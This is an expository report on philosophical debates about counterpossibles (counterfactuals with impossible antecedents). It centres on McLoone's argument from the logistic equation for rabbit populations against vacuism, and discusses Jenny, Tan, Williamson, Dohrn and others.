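# McLoone's "Calculus and Counterpossibles in Science" and the argument from scientific practice

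## Counterpossibles and the argument from scientific practice

A counterfactual is a conditional of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case", where A is the antecedent and C is the consequent. Most counterfactuals concern things that could have happened, such as "If it had not snowed last night, the train would have been on time". A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. Kocurek's survey *Counterpossibles* gives the example "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have ended world hunger". The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed he had found a way to construct, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle, but no such construction can exist. The example sounds plainly false, but on the standard theory of counterfactuals every counterpossible is true, whatever its consequent.

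Some philosophers think that science gives a reason to reject the view that all counterpossibles are true, because scientists rely on counterpossibles and do not treat them all as true. Matthias Jenny argued for this with examples from the theory of computation, and Peter Tan with examples from physics and chemistry. In *Calculus and counterpossibles in science*, Brian McLoone (2020) adds an example from population biology, a differential equation whose assumptions no rabbit population could possibly meet. It seems true that a rabbit population meeting those assumptions would level off, and false that it would die out.

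### Three grades of impossibility

Some counterfactuals have antecedents that are impossible only because of the laws of nature. Tan (2019), in *Counternomics*, a dissertation on such counterfactuals, gives the example "if there were no hydrogen bonding, water would be gaseous at room temperature". Most philosophers assume that the laws could have been different, so these conditionals do not usually count as counterpossibles.

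Other scenarios are metaphysically impossible, which means the nature of the things involved rules them out even where logic and mathematics do not. Kocurek gives the example of water being hydrogen peroxide. Water is H2O, and a liquid made of other molecules would be a different substance, even if it looked and tasted like water. Chemists had to discover this, because the words "water is hydrogen peroxide" contain no contradiction. According to Williamson's *Counterpossibles*, metaphysical possibility is the widest kind of objective possibility. It does not depend on what anyone knows. Everyone knows that thinking has occurred, but the universe could have stayed lifeless forever, so "if thinking had never occurred, science would have flourished" is an ordinary false counterfactual.

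The strictest grade is logical impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a proposition logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. In this report, "logically impossible" also covers anything that conflicts with provable mathematics, such as squaring the circle. Anything logically impossible is also metaphysically impossible, so a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible in either sense is a counterpossible.

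### Why the standard theory makes them all true

The standard theory comes from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Slightly simplified, the truth condition is this:

"If A were the case, C would be the case" is true exactly when C is true in all the closest possible worlds where A is true.

The closest worlds are those that differ from the actual one as little as the truth of A allows. To evaluate the sentence about the train, one looks at worlds where it did not snow and everything else stayed as similar as possible, and checks whether the train was on time. With an impossible antecedent the check goes differently:

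1. If A is impossible, there is no possible world at which A is true. So there are no closest A-worlds.
2. "C is true at all the closest A-worlds" is then a claim about all the members of an empty class. Nothing in the class can be a counterexample, so the claim is true for any C.

Kocurek compares the second step to the claim that all the zebras in an office are wearing pants, which is true if there are no zebras in the office. Lewis was content for counterpossibles to be true in this way, and imagined someone shrugging at an impossible supposition and saying, "If that were so, anything you like would be true!"

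On the standard theory, two counterpossibles with the same antecedent and opposite consequents are both true. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) discusses a pair that goes back to Daniel Nolan. One is that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the South American mountains would have cared; the other is that they would not have cared. Almost everyone's first reaction is that the first sentence is false, because the children could not have known and so would not have cared.

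Williamson also has an argument that all counterpossibles are true which does not rely on closest worlds. Its premise is that if A could not be true without C also being true, then C would be the case if A were. An impossible A could not be true at all, so it could not be true without C, whatever C is. Treating all counterpossibles as false instead would be awkward, since "if A were the case, A would be the case" ought to be true for every A.

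A counterpossible is vacuously true if it is true only because its antecedent is impossible, whatever the consequent. Vacuism is the view that all counterpossibles are vacuously true. Non-vacuism is the view that some are false, and that some are true for a reason other than the impossibility of the antecedent. Non-vacuists, including Berto and colleagues, commonly keep the truth condition above but remove the word "possible". The closest worlds where Hobbes squares the circle are then impossible worlds, or ways things could not be, and at those worlds the children can still not care.

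Williamson, the best-known living defender of vacuism, insists that vacuists can accept that counterpossibles are useful and informative. On the vacuist view, "If Fermat's Last Theorem were false, 2 + 2 would be 5" is true because the theorem is a necessary truth. But Andrew Wiles could not have used that sentence to shorten his proof, since nobody was in a position to know it before the theorem had a proof. So a true and useful counterpossible does not refute vacuism, though a false one would.

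### The argument

By the time Jenny and Tan wrote, the debate had stalled. Non-vacuists had a stock of sentences that sound false. Vacuists had a simple theory with many other successes, along with explanations of why speakers might misjudge these odd cases. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, describes an impasse between intuitive judgments and theoretical virtues, and looks to science for evidence of another kind. The argument from scientific practice runs as follows:

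1. Scientists rely on certain counterfactuals in their work.
2. The antecedents of these counterfactuals are impossible.
3. Scientists treat some of them as false and others as informatively true.
4. A theory of what counterfactuals mean should defer to good scientific practice.
5. So some counterpossibles are false and others are informatively true, and vacuism is wrong.

The false conditionals in the third premise count against vacuism, and the true ones prevent the theorist from simply declaring all counterpossibles false instead.

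The argument depends heavily on its fourth premise, which Jenny calls "philosophical humility". In Jenny's fairly narrow version, when an established science studies some phenomenon, philosophers should not let their own theories persuade them that the phenomenon does not exist. Jenny concedes that experts on computation are not experts on the meaning of "if", so their willingness to assert one conditional and deny another is, by itself, just one more piece of evidence. Dickson (2022), in *Against Vacuism*, calls for more deference and holds that if good practice leads scientists to call a counterpossible false, their verdict outweighs the logical theory. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart (2022), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, an experimental study that shares its main title with Jenny's paper, distinguish two possible conclusions. If scientists do reason with counterpossibles non-vacuously,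 vacuism looks inadequate as a description of how people reason. The conclusion that it is also wrong about how people *should* reason requires the further premise that scientific reasoning is a model of good reasoning.

### Tan's three cases: diamond, water and Bohr's atom

Tan's examples come from three different activities: explaining, modeling and reasoning about discarded theories.

The explanation concerns why diamond conducts electricity badly, although carbon in some other solid forms conducts it well. Diamond's covalent bonds, in which neighboring atoms share electrons, use up the electrons that would otherwise be free to carry a current. Tan expresses this dependence with the counterfactual that if diamond had not been covalently bonded, it would have been a better conductor.

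Dickson sets out Tan's reply to the suggestion that diamond could have been bonded differently, which covers two ways of saying what diamond is. If diamond is by definition a substance with a certain microscopic structure, then anything bonded otherwise is not diamond. If diamond is instead whatever plays a certain role in science, it still could not have been bonded differently, because nothing without that structure could do what diamond does. Either way, the antecedent of Tan's conditional is metaphysically impossible. Vacuists agree that the conditional is true, but they must also accept its opposite, that diamond without covalent bonds would *not* have been a better conductor. This seems false at first glance, as Dohrn grants in *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles* before criticizing the argument.

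Tan's second case makes the false conditional explicit. Calculating the motion of a liquid molecule by molecule is too complicated, so scientists often model water as a continuous, incompressible medium with no particles. Tan imagines a group of scientists with two such models, M1 and M2, which assign water different viscosities. The group studies how waves behave when they hit a rough surface, and finds that real waves move very nearly as in M1 and less like M2. According to Tan, the scientists will now accept that if water were a continuous, incompressible medium, it would behave as M1 predicts, and reject the same conditional with M2 in place of M1.

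The antecedent here is impossible for much the same reasons as before. Water is H2O, and H2O consists of separate molecules. Tan argues that the antecedent is impossible even if water is defined by what it does, because water dissolves solids made of particles and a truly continuous, incompressible medium could never do that. This is the closest of the three cases to McLoone's, since both involve a model that replaces separate things with a smooth quantity. However, Tan invented the scientists and their two models, so the example shows how modelers might reason, not what any of them actually said.

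Niels Bohr's theory of the atom is impossible in the strictest sense. Tan's argument about it, which Dohrn and Dickson both reproduce, has the form of a textbook refutation. If Bohr's theory had been true, observers would have found that an electron in its lowest energy state has an angular momentum of ħ, the reduced Planck constant. They find that the value is zero, so Bohr's theory is false. The first premise is a counterpossible because Bohr combined classical assumptions with quantum ones. Some parts of the theory represent the orbiting electron as radiating energy and others represent it as not radiating, and a theory that contains a contradiction could not have been true.

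Vacuists can accept every line of that refutation, but they must also accept that if Bohr's theory had been true, observers would *not* have found the value ħ. Dickson guesses, plausibly, that particle physicists would call this conditional false, and would call true the conditional that if Bohr's theory had been true, observers would have found ħ.

### Jenny's two conditionals

Jenny's evidence comes from computability theory, a branch of mathematics whose textbooks contain such conditionals, or something very close to them. The theory deals with problems that each consist of infinitely many yes-or-no questions. A problem is decidable if there is an algorithm for it, an explicit procedure that a person or machine could follow mechanically to get the right answer to each question in finitely many steps. For example, truth tables provide an algorithm for finding out whether a sentence of elementary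 propositional logic is a tautology.

Three undecidable problems matter for the example. The validity problem is to determine whether any given sentence in the richer logic of "all" and "some" is logically valid. The halting problem is to determine whether a computer with a given input will ever stop running. The problem of arithmetical truth is to determine which sentences of arithmetic are true. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the validity problem is undecidable.

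Undecidable problems can still be compared. Problem A is reducible to problem B if a method for deciding B would also provide a method for deciding A. The halting problem is reducible to the validity problem, because for any computer and input one can write down a logical sentence that is valid exactly if the computer stops. Arithmetical truth is not reducible to the validity problem. No algorithm turns answers about validity into answers to every question of arithmetic. Jenny states the two facts as counterfactuals:

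- If the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable too. (True.)
- If the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be decidable too. (False.)

Jenny argues briefly that the shared antecedent is impossible. Algorithms are abstract objects, like numbers, and do not depend on what people invent. Such objects exist necessarily or not at all, so if there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there could not have been one. A god might know which sentences are valid without using an algorithm, but even a god could not use one that does not exist.

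A theory based only on possible worlds cannot give these two conditionals different truth values, because the halting problem and arithmetical truth are decidable at exactly the same possible worlds, namely none. Calling all counterpossibles false would not help either, because the first conditional is true.

A vacuist might reply that these sentences are not counterfactuals, only a loose way of stating that one thing necessarily implies another. Jenny tests this reply by adding an assumption to the antecedent. If A necessarily implies C, then A together with any further assumption still necessarily implies C. Computability theorists accept that arithmetical truth would still be undecidable if the validity problem were decidable, but they do not accept that it would still be undecidable if both were decidable. The added assumption turns a truth into a falsehood, which is typical of counterfactuals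 and cannot happen with necessary implication.

Jenny also thinks that the subject cannot do without these conditionals. Martin Davis's 1958 textbook introduces the topic with the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?", and Jenny quotes similar wording from textbooks by Hartley Rogers and Herbert Enderton. If reducibility is what such sentences express, and vacuism is correct, then every problem is reducible to every undecidable problem, because the conditional that defines the relation has an impossible antecedent. One problem would fail to be reducible to another only when the first is undecidable and the second is decidable, so the theory of reducibility would collapse into the theory of decidability. But Stephen Kleene and Emil Post showed in 1954 that there are pairs of problems neither of which is reducible to the other, which would be impossible on the vacuist reading.

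## McLoone's case from differential equations

McLoone's example uses a differential equation, which relates a quantity to its rate of change. McLoone's conditionals depend only on what follows mathematically from this one well-known equation, whereas Tan's imaginary scientists need observations to choose between their two models of water.

### The logistic equation

Ecologists use the logistic equation to model a population in a habitat that can support only so many individuals:

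dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

Here N is the population size and t is time, so dN/dt is how fast the population is growing at a given moment. The carrying capacity, K, is the number of individuals the habitat can support. The intrinsic growth rate, r, is how fast the population would grow, per individual, if there were no such limit. While N is much smaller than K, the part in brackets is close to 1 and the population grows almost exponentially. As N approaches K, the part in brackets shrinks toward 0 and growth slows.

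Suppose a habitat can support 100 rabbits, 10 rabbits live there at the start, and r is 0.5 per month. The solution is then N = 100/(1 + 9e^(−0.5t)), which gives these sizes:

| Months | Rabbits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 15.5 |
| 5 | 57.5 |
| 10 | 94.3 |
| 20 | 99.96 |

The fractions come from the use of calculus. To find dN/dt at a moment, one divides the change in N over a short interval by the length of the interval, and finds the value the result approaches as the interval gets shorter. A real rabbit population changes in jumps, so its growth rate is zero between one birth or death and the next. When an eleventh rabbit arrives, N rises by 1 at once. Dividing 1 by shorter and shorter intervals gives numbers that grow without limit, so the population has no growth rate at that moment. In the model, however, the population starts growing at 4.5 rabbits per month, and takes about six days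 to get from 10 to 11, passing through every value in between.

McLoone holds that rabbits are necessarily discrete, meaning that it is part of their nature to come in whole numbers. If so, no growing rabbit population could satisfy the equation. Williamson agrees. In a 2017 essay that McLoone, Grützner and Stuart quote, he describes such a model of population change as "metaphysically incapable of having instances", though he notes that the equations are mathematically consistent.

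An exception is a population that always stays at exactly 0 or K, which would satisfy the equation with whole rabbits because its growth rate would be zero. The antecedent is impossible only if the population starts at some other size, like the 10 rabbits above.

### Leveling off and dying out

The two conditionals in *Calculus and counterpossibles in science* are, with slight changes of wording:

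- If a population of rabbits met the assumptions of the logistic equation, its size would eventually equal the carrying capacity.
- If a population of rabbits met the assumptions of the logistic equation, it would eventually go extinct.

Vacuists count both conditionals as true because their shared antecedent is impossible. McLoone counts the leveling-off conditional as true and the extinction conditional as false, on mathematical grounds. As long as N is between 0 and K, the right-hand side of the equation is positive, so the population keeps growing and can never fall to zero. This reasoning doesn't use the fact that continuous rabbits are impossible.

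The leveling-off conditional needs correcting. In the solution above, 9e^(−0.5t) shrinks but never reaches 0, so N is always less than 100, though after 20 months it is only 0.04 of a rabbit short. When some biologists in a survey made this point, McLoone, Grützner and Stuart attributed it to a misunderstanding of the model, but the biologists were right about populations that start below K. The consequent should be that the population would come as close as you like to the carrying capacity and stay at least that close. This follows from the equation, which also excludes extinction, so McLoone's argument still works. Read literally, the original conditional is one more false counterpossible.

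Philosophers can construct similar pairs of conditionals wherever scientists apply calculus to things that come in separate units. McLoone, Grützner and Stuart mention water molecules, firms and coronavirus infections. This makes the example hard to dismiss as a curiosity. But they concede that McLoone, like Tan, took scientific reasoning and put it into counterfactual form afterwards. The two conditionals are a philosopher's way of expressing what ecologists do with the equation.

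One might also doubt that anyone can think about continuous rabbits. The philosopher of science Michael Weisberg raised a similar objection to fictionalism, the view that scientific models are about imaginary systems, when he claimed that many of these systems are unimaginable. McLoone (2019), in *Thumper the Infinitesimal Rabbit*, replied that Weisberg's claim is plausible on one account of imagination but not on another, more defensible one. If McLoone is right, people can entertain the antecedent of the rabbit conditionals and reason from it, even though it is impossible.

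### McLoone's answer to Williamson

Williamson accepts that some counterpossibles sound false. *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* opens with "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "If whales were fish, they would behave exactly as they do", which sound like rival claims. Williamson thinks these impressions are pre-theoretic or pre-reflective, and that people will correct them once they apply a proper theory of counterfactuals.

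McLoone replies that "pre-theoretic" and "pre-reflective" mean different things, a reply that Dickson (2023) sets out in detail in *An Investigation into the Nature of Mathematical Objects*. A judgment is pre-theoretic if the person making it has not consulted a particular semantic theory, and pre-reflective if it is likely to change on further thought. The judgments about rabbits are pre-theoretic but not pre-reflective, because someone who thinks harder about the logistic equation will only become more confident that it excludes extinction.

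Stalnaker's work on conditionals is a precedent for trusting judgments of this kind. "If I struck this match, it would light" can be true while "If this match had spent the night in water and I struck it, it would light" is false. With the conditionals of elementary logic, as with necessary implication in Jenny's test, adding an assumption cannot make a true conditional false. Stalnaker kept these judgments and changed the theory, and his new theory is one source of the standard account that Williamson now defends.

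Williamson has a precedent for the opposite choice. "Every golden mountain is a valley" sounds false, but it is true in modern logic, like the earlier claim about zebras, and Williamson regards this treatment as a vital step forward for logic. So a theory with enough advantages can sometimes override a firm judgment. Berto and colleagues object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute. The sentence about mountains is vacuously true because there are no golden mountains, but non-vacuists think there are impossible circumstances in which the antecedent of a counterpossible is true. McLoone responds that the treatment of golden mountains brought clear advantages, and that Williamson has not identified any comparable advantage of vacuism.

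### CLOSURE and EQUIVALENCE

Williamson warns that non-vacuists may have to reject "elementary principles of the pure logic of counterfactual conditionals". He does not list them, but McLoone finds two candidates among the axioms that Williamson uses elsewhere. Below, A □→ B means "if A were the case, B would be the case", and ⊢ means "it is provable that". The other symbols are the usual ones for "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if and only if" (≡) and the simple "if … then" of elementary logic (→).

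- **CLOSURE:** If ⊢ (B₁ ∧ … ∧ Bₙ) → C, then ⊢ ((A □→ B₁) ∧ … ∧ (A □→ Bₙ)) → (A □→ C). In other words, if certain things would be the case if A were, then whatever provably follows from them would be the case too.
- **EQUIVALENCE:** If ⊢ A ≡ A*, then ⊢ (A □→ B) ≡ (A* □→ B). In other words, replacing an antecedent with a provably equivalent one makes no difference to the truth of the counterfactual.

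Both look harmless, but Berto and colleagues show that CLOSURE has a consequence non-vacuists will dislike. The derivation also uses REFLEXIVITY, the principle that A □→ A is always true, which both sides accept.

1. ⊢ (P ∧ ¬P) → (Q ∧ ¬Q), because in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction.
2. By CLOSURE, ⊢ (A □→ (P ∧ ¬P)) → (A □→ (Q ∧ ¬Q)), for any A.
3. Let A be P ∧ ¬P. Then ⊢ ((P ∧ ¬P) □→ (P ∧ ¬P)) → ((P ∧ ¬P) □→ (Q ∧ ¬Q)).
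4. By REFLEXIVITY, ⊢ (P ∧ ¬P) □→ (P ∧ ¬P).
5. So ⊢ (P ∧ ¬P) □→ (Q ∧ ¬Q).

Any contradiction therefore counterfactually implies any other. For example, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. Non-vacuists think this is false, so they have a reason to reject CLOSURE. They can still accept it whenever A is possible, which leaves ordinary counterfactual reasoning unchanged. Berto and colleagues show that this restricted version holds in their system if every possible world is closer to the actual one than any impossible world is.

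McLoone again uses Hobbes to argue against EQUIVALENCE. It seems true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become famous as a mathematician, but false that he would have become famous if he had squared it in secret, since nobody would have known. Yet both antecedents are provably false, which makes them provably equivalent, so EQUIVALENCE implies that the two conditionals are both true or both false. A non-vacuist will say that counterfactuals are hyperintensional, which means that replacing an antecedent with a necessarily equivalent one can change the conditional's truth value.

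McLoone concludes that only someone who is already a vacuist has to accept the two principles. This blocks Williamson's objection but does not give a vacuist much reason to give up vacuism. CLOSURE describes how people normally reason from a supposition, by drawing out its consequences, and a vacuist could reasonably count its simplicity and generality in its favor.

### Do the rabbits need either principle to fail?

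The contradiction about 2 and 3 and the two antecedents about Hobbes all conflict with provable mathematics, whereas "Some rabbits form a continuous population" is impossible because of what rabbits are, and no theorem of logic or calculus refutes it. So the case for rejecting CLOSURE and EQUIVALENCE does not apply to the rabbit example.

First, we cannot derive the extinction conditional from CLOSURE. To do so, we would need extinction to follow provably from other things that would be true of the population, but according to the equation, the population would keep growing. We also cannot derive extinction from a contradiction, because the antecedent does not contain one. A contradiction would arise only if we added that rabbits are discrete, and CLOSURE does not allow us to add a truth to a supposition just because that truth is necessary.

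McLoone can even use CLOSURE to argue for the leveling-off conditional. By REFLEXIVITY, if some rabbits met the assumptions of the logistic equation, they would meet those assumptions. The assumptions provably entail that the population approaches K. So, by CLOSURE, if some rabbits met the assumptions, the population would approach K. This is the most direct argument for the conditional, and someone who rejected CLOSURE altogether would need another one.

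EQUIVALENCE is not a problem either. "Rabbits are continuous" and "water is hydrogen peroxide" are necessarily equivalent, since both are false at every possible world, but neither can be proved from the other. EQUIVALENCE therefore allows counterfactuals with these antecedents to have different truth values. Only a stronger principle that covered all *necessarily* equivalent antecedents would rule this out.

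The rule that does have to go is the premise of Williamson's argument for vacuism from the previous section, that whatever is necessarily implied is also counterfactually implied:

□(A → C) → (A □→ C)

Here □ means "necessarily". A continuous population of rabbits is impossible, so it is necessarily true, in the thin sense of →, that if there is one, it goes extinct. The rule then yields the extinction conditional, so anyone who thinks that conditional is false must reject the rule, at least for impossible antecedents.

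This is a problem for Williamson, who explains knowledge of necessity in terms of counterfactuals. As Berto and colleagues describe his account, "necessarily A" is equivalent to "if A were false, a contradiction would be true", so one learns that something is necessary by supposing it false and finding that a contradiction results. On McLoone's view the rabbits are a counterexample, since they are necessarily discrete, but supposing otherwise leads to a smooth curve and no contradiction. Berto and colleagues propose replacing the contradiction with a special sentence that is true at every impossible world and at no possible one. The equivalence then holds again, provided that possible worlds are always closer than impossible ones. This may seem to presuppose knowledge of what is possible, but they answer that Williamson's version does too, since it relies on knowing that contradictions *cannot*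 be true.

### A semantics with impossible worlds

McLoone, Grützner and Stuart present a semantics that gives the desired verdicts on the rabbit conditionals, and describe it as considerably simpler than the one in McLoone's own paper. It has four parts:

1. There are possible worlds and impossible worlds. Every world of either kind is consistent, and whatever follows by logic or mathematics from what is true at a world is also true there.
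2. "Necessarily" means "at all possible worlds", and "possibly" means "at some possible world". Impossible worlds do not count.
3. For every proposition that is logically and mathematically consistent, there is a world, possible or impossible, where it is true.
4. "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true if some world where A and B are both true is closer to the actual world than any world where A is true and B is false. For this purpose all worlds count, including impossible ones.

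"Necessarily, rabbits are discrete" is true because rabbits are discrete at every possible world. But the assumption that a population of rabbits grows continuously according to the logistic equation is mathematically consistent, so by the third part it is true at some world. That world must be impossible.

In its corrected form, the leveling-off conditional is true. At every world where the rabbits satisfy the equation, the population comes as close to K as you like, because this follows mathematically from the equation and mathematical truths hold at every world. The conditional is not vacuously true, since there are worlds where the rabbits satisfy the equation.

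The extinction conditional is false for the same reason. The equation excludes extinction, so the population survives in every world where the rabbits satisfy it. The antecedent and consequent are therefore not both true in any world.

Neither verdict depends on which worlds are closest. Closeness matters only for questions the equation doesn't settle, such as whether the continuous rabbits would have long ears. Presumably they would, because worlds where rabbits keep their long ears are more like the actual world, but that answer doesn't rely on calculus.

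The impossible worlds in this semantics obey classical logic, whereas in those of Berto and colleagues the premises of a valid argument can be true without its conclusion. Berto and colleagues remark in a footnote that principles like CLOSURE hold if impossible worlds have to obey the relevant logic. So CLOSURE and EQUIVALENCE both hold for consistent antecedents in the semantics that McLoone, Grützner and Stuart use for the rabbits, although later in the same paper they advise non-vacuists to reject both principles. They restrict the semantics to antecedents that conflict with metaphysics and leave open what to do about those that conflict with logic or mathematics, such as Hobbes squaring the circle. Other non-vacuists have also kept classical logic. *Classical Counterpossibles* (French, Girard and Ripley 2020) presents four classical theories of counterfactuals and necessity. Two of them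 allow no vacuously true counterfactuals, and two allow them only when the antecedent is inconceivable as well as impossible.

Whether any world in this semantics can make the antecedent true depends on what N stands for. If N is the number of members in a set of rabbits, it is a whole number as a matter of mathematics, so "N is 15.5" is as impossible as squaring the circle, and no world makes it true. For the antecedent to be true at some world, N has to be an *amount* of rabbit, measured on a continuous scale as water is measured in liters. The antecedent then means that rabbits are the kind of thing that comes in amounts, which is false of rabbits by their nature but contradicts no theorem.

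## Can the science be explained without non-vacuous counterpossibles?

Dohrn takes no side on whether vacuism is true and argues only that science does not commit anyone to rejecting it. Philosophers should defer to what scientists do, but when a philosopher restates scientific reasoning as a counterpossible, the restatement is itself philosophy. If scientists could reason just as well with ordinary counterfactuals, vacuous counterpossibles or simple comparisons, their success would not support non-vacuism.

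### Replacing Tan's and Jenny's conditionals

Tan's conditional about diamond is the easiest to replace. Dohrn replaces the supposition that diamond lacks covalent bonds with one about the matter that makes up a diamond. If an intervention had undone the covalent bonds of that matter, the matter would have been a better conductor. This antecedent seems possible, because the matter would stop being diamond. The new conditional also suits James Woodward's theory of explanation, which Tan uses. On this theory, we explain something by saying what would happen under some intervention, and we must be able to describe that intervention coherently. If having covalent bonds is part of being diamond, nobody can coherently describe an intervention that removes the bonds and leaves the diamond.

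The new version seems to leave out nothing of scientific interest. Strong heating without air does something similar in practice, turning diamond into graphite, another form of carbon, where one of each atom's four outer electrons is free to move and carry a current. (Graphite has covalent bonds too, so both conditionals should be about how many electrons the bonds tie up.) But no possible intervention would make rabbits continuous, so this strategy does not help with McLoone's example.

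The refutation of Bohr's theory needs no replacement, because it works even if its first premise is vacuously true. Logically, it would work with any false consequent, including "2 + 2 = 5". According to Dohrn, the argument is informative because its consequent is a particular prediction, so we learn which observation counted against the theory.

This does not explain why a physicist would call the opposite conditional false. For that, Dohrn suggests an epistemic reading, which concerns what someone could once have believed. Tan imagines a physics teacher saying that if the classical mechanics of the atom had been true, the Stern–Gerlach experiment would not have detected the effects of electron spin. The teacher may be passing on what a physicist could have said before the experiment: "If classical mechanics is right about atoms, this experiment will not detect any such effects." Physicists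 could still believe classical mechanics at that time, so its impossibility does not matter. However, Williamson doubts that counterfactuals have a separate epistemic reading, and Dohrn accepts that the suggestion fails if Williamson is right. The suggestion also works only for theories that someone once took seriously, so it does not cover ecological models that allow fractions of a rabbit, which no ecologist ever thought possible.

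For Jenny's conditionals about computability, Dohrn explains why experts accept one and reject the other, without assuming that the rejected one is really false. The explanation is a rule of thumb:

- Accept "if A, C" provisionally if there is an argument from A to C that ignores whether A is possible.
- Reject it provisionally if there is such an argument from A to the denial of C, and none from A to C.

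The arguments have to meet the standards of the field. Experts accept the first conditional because the halting problem reduces to the validity problem, and the reduction works however one gets the answers about validity. They reject the second because arithmetical truth does not reduce to the validity problem.

These verdicts can be useful even if some of them are wrong. In his textbook, Hartley Rogers compares technical definitions of reducibility with intuitive examples, and rejects one because it excludes an intuitively reducible case. For this purpose, the intuitions only have to sort the examples correctly. Dohrn compares these intuitions to people's naive physics, which is false but predicts the behavior of everyday objects well. Rogers's preferred definition uses an "oracle", an imaginary device that supplies the answers to a problem, so nobody has to ask whether an algorithm could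 supply them.

One drawback is that, if vacuism is true, explaining reducibility with a counterfactual is literally a mistake, though a helpful one. Anyone who accepts Jenny's principle of philosophical humility will dislike this. Dohrn can answer that Rogers does not explicitly deny any counterpossible and writes only of what we "could" obtain if we were given a method.

A more serious difficulty is what it means to ignore whether A is possible when A is provably impossible. Williamson discusses the conditional "If 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would also be divisible by 3", which sounds false because consecutive numbers are never both multiples of 3. But mathematics also supports it. 288 is divisible by 3, so if 289 were too, their difference, 1, would also be divisible by 3. Adding 1 to 289 would then give another multiple of 3, 290. Since there are arguments both ways, Dohrn's rule does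 not let us reject the conditional.

The validity problem raises the same difficulty. Church's and Turing's proofs lead from its decidability to a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the decidability of arithmetical truth. Dohrn asks whether someone who did not yet believe the antecedent impossible could accept the argument, and such a person could accept every step of those proofs. The rule works better for the rabbits, because the assumptions of the logistic equation are mathematically consistent and no proof leads from them to extinction.

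### Comparing rabbits with a curve

Dohrn's proposal for scientific models does not use conditionals at all. With the consequent corrected as before, it goes like this for the rabbits:

1. Describe a population of rabbits that meets the assumptions of the logistic equation.
2. Deduce that its size approaches the carrying capacity.
3. Note that real rabbit populations behave much like the one described.
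4. Conclude that real rabbit populations tend toward the carrying capacity.

Scientists can make such a comparison more exact by listing similarities and differences. For example, real planets have size, unlike the points that represent them in a model, but both obey the same law of gravity.

Dohrn points out that McLoone's leveling-off conditional implies nothing by itself about actual rabbits, so ecologists who used it would still need a comparison with them. One can also state the contrast between the two conditionals more plainly, by saying that leveling off follows mathematically from the assumptions and extinction does not. McLoone claims only that modelers are *permitted* to use non-vacuous counterpossibles. Dohrn answers that this permission may depend on non-vacuism, in which case it cannot support that view.

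This is a strong objection to McLoone, because even in the impossible-worlds semantics for the rabbits, mathematical consequence alone settles both conditionals. The comparison leaves unclear what the description in step 1 describes, since no possible population of rabbits fits it. Dohrn is content to leave the question open, but a formulation he recommends, by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, offers an answer: if a population had certain features, it would behave in a certain way. This does not mention rabbits, and a population of something else might be continuous. If so, the conditional is an ordinary counterfactual, and the corresponding conditional about extinction is false on the standard theory.

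Step 3 also needs a time limit. In standard models where whole rabbits are born and die at random, a population with limited room is certain to die out eventually, because a long enough run of deaths will occur. If births well exceed deaths while the population is small, a population in a habitat that holds 100 rabbits can last far longer than any ecologist's study. So a population of whole rabbits can behave much like a continuous one for centuries and still die out when the continuous one would not. The impossible assumption therefore matters to the question that McLoone's extinction conditional raises.

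In a later paper, *Modals model models*, Dohrn (2023) gives counterfactuals a central place in modeling, arguing that modelers imagine a departure from reality, work out what would be the case, and then draw conclusions about the real world. This account also leaves vacuism open. One could give up the standard theory, add impossible worlds to it, or keep it and reason with intuitions about counterpossibles instead of their truth values.

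Dohrn's new complaint is that McLoone puts too much into the antecedent. If the antecedent contains the whole equation, the consequent follows by ordinary deduction and the counterfactual adds little. The alternative, modeled on Tan's examples, is a conditional whose antecedent is only that rabbits are continuous and whose consequent is that their numbers would follow the logistic equation and so end up at the carrying capacity. If this conditional is true, it reveals a tendency of real rabbits that other conditions obscure. But it is much less certain than McLoone's conditional, since the number of continuous rabbits might follow some other equation. Dohrn grants that the antecedent may need further assumptions, and adding enough of them to make the conditional certain would bring it close to McLoone's version.

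### Models as make-believe

Some philosophers explain scientific counterfactuals by comparing models to fiction. Iranzo-Ribera (2022), in *Scientific counterfactuals as make-believe*, builds on Kendall Walton's theory that works of fiction are props in games of make-believe. A prop, together with rules the players accept, determines what they are to imagine. In a scientific counterfactual, the antecedent is the prop, and the rules include mathematics, logic and known physical principles. The counterfactual is true in the game if the players are to imagine its consequent.

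An example is Tan's conditional that water without hydrogen bonds would be a gas at room temperature. Hydrogen also forms compounds with sulfur, selenium and tellurium, which are chemically similar to oxygen. The molecules of these compounds attract one another more weakly than water molecules do, and the compounds' boiling points rise almost in a straight line with molecular mass. Extending the line to the mass of a water molecule gives a boiling point of about −70 or −80 °C. The players are therefore to imagine that the water is a gas, without ever having to ask whether water could have lacked hydrogen bonds. Similarly, they are to imagine the continuous rabbit population leveling off and surviving.

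This account distinguishes the two rabbit conditionals without using impossible worlds, but only by their truth in a game. Iranzo-Ribera accepts that modelers need a separate theory of scientific representation to get from truth in the game to truths about the world. A vacuist could therefore agree that this is how modelers think and still hold that both conditionals are literally true. Dohrn prefers counterfactuals to fiction because they connect directly to reality, since one can infer C from "if A, C" and A. This inference is little help with the rabbit conditionals, because A is never true.

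McLoone's 2019 paper on imagining continuous rabbits describes modelers as playing a game of counterfactual make-believe. Iranzo-Ribera objects that if the consequent follows deductively from the antecedent, make-believe seems to have no role. Dohrn makes much the same complaint about McLoone's counterpossibles.

### Williamson's explanation of the mistake

Vacuists need to explain why the extinction conditional sounds so plainly false. Williamson thinks that people normally assess "if A, C" by supposing A and asking whether C holds under that supposition. As a result, once they accept "if A, C", they reject "if A, not C". This rule is reliable when A is possible, because the two conditionals cannot then both be true. But people do not check whether A is possible, so they also apply the rule to counterpossibles, where vacuism implies that both conditionals are true. For example, a biologist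 who works out that the continuous rabbits would survive will reject the claim that they would die out.

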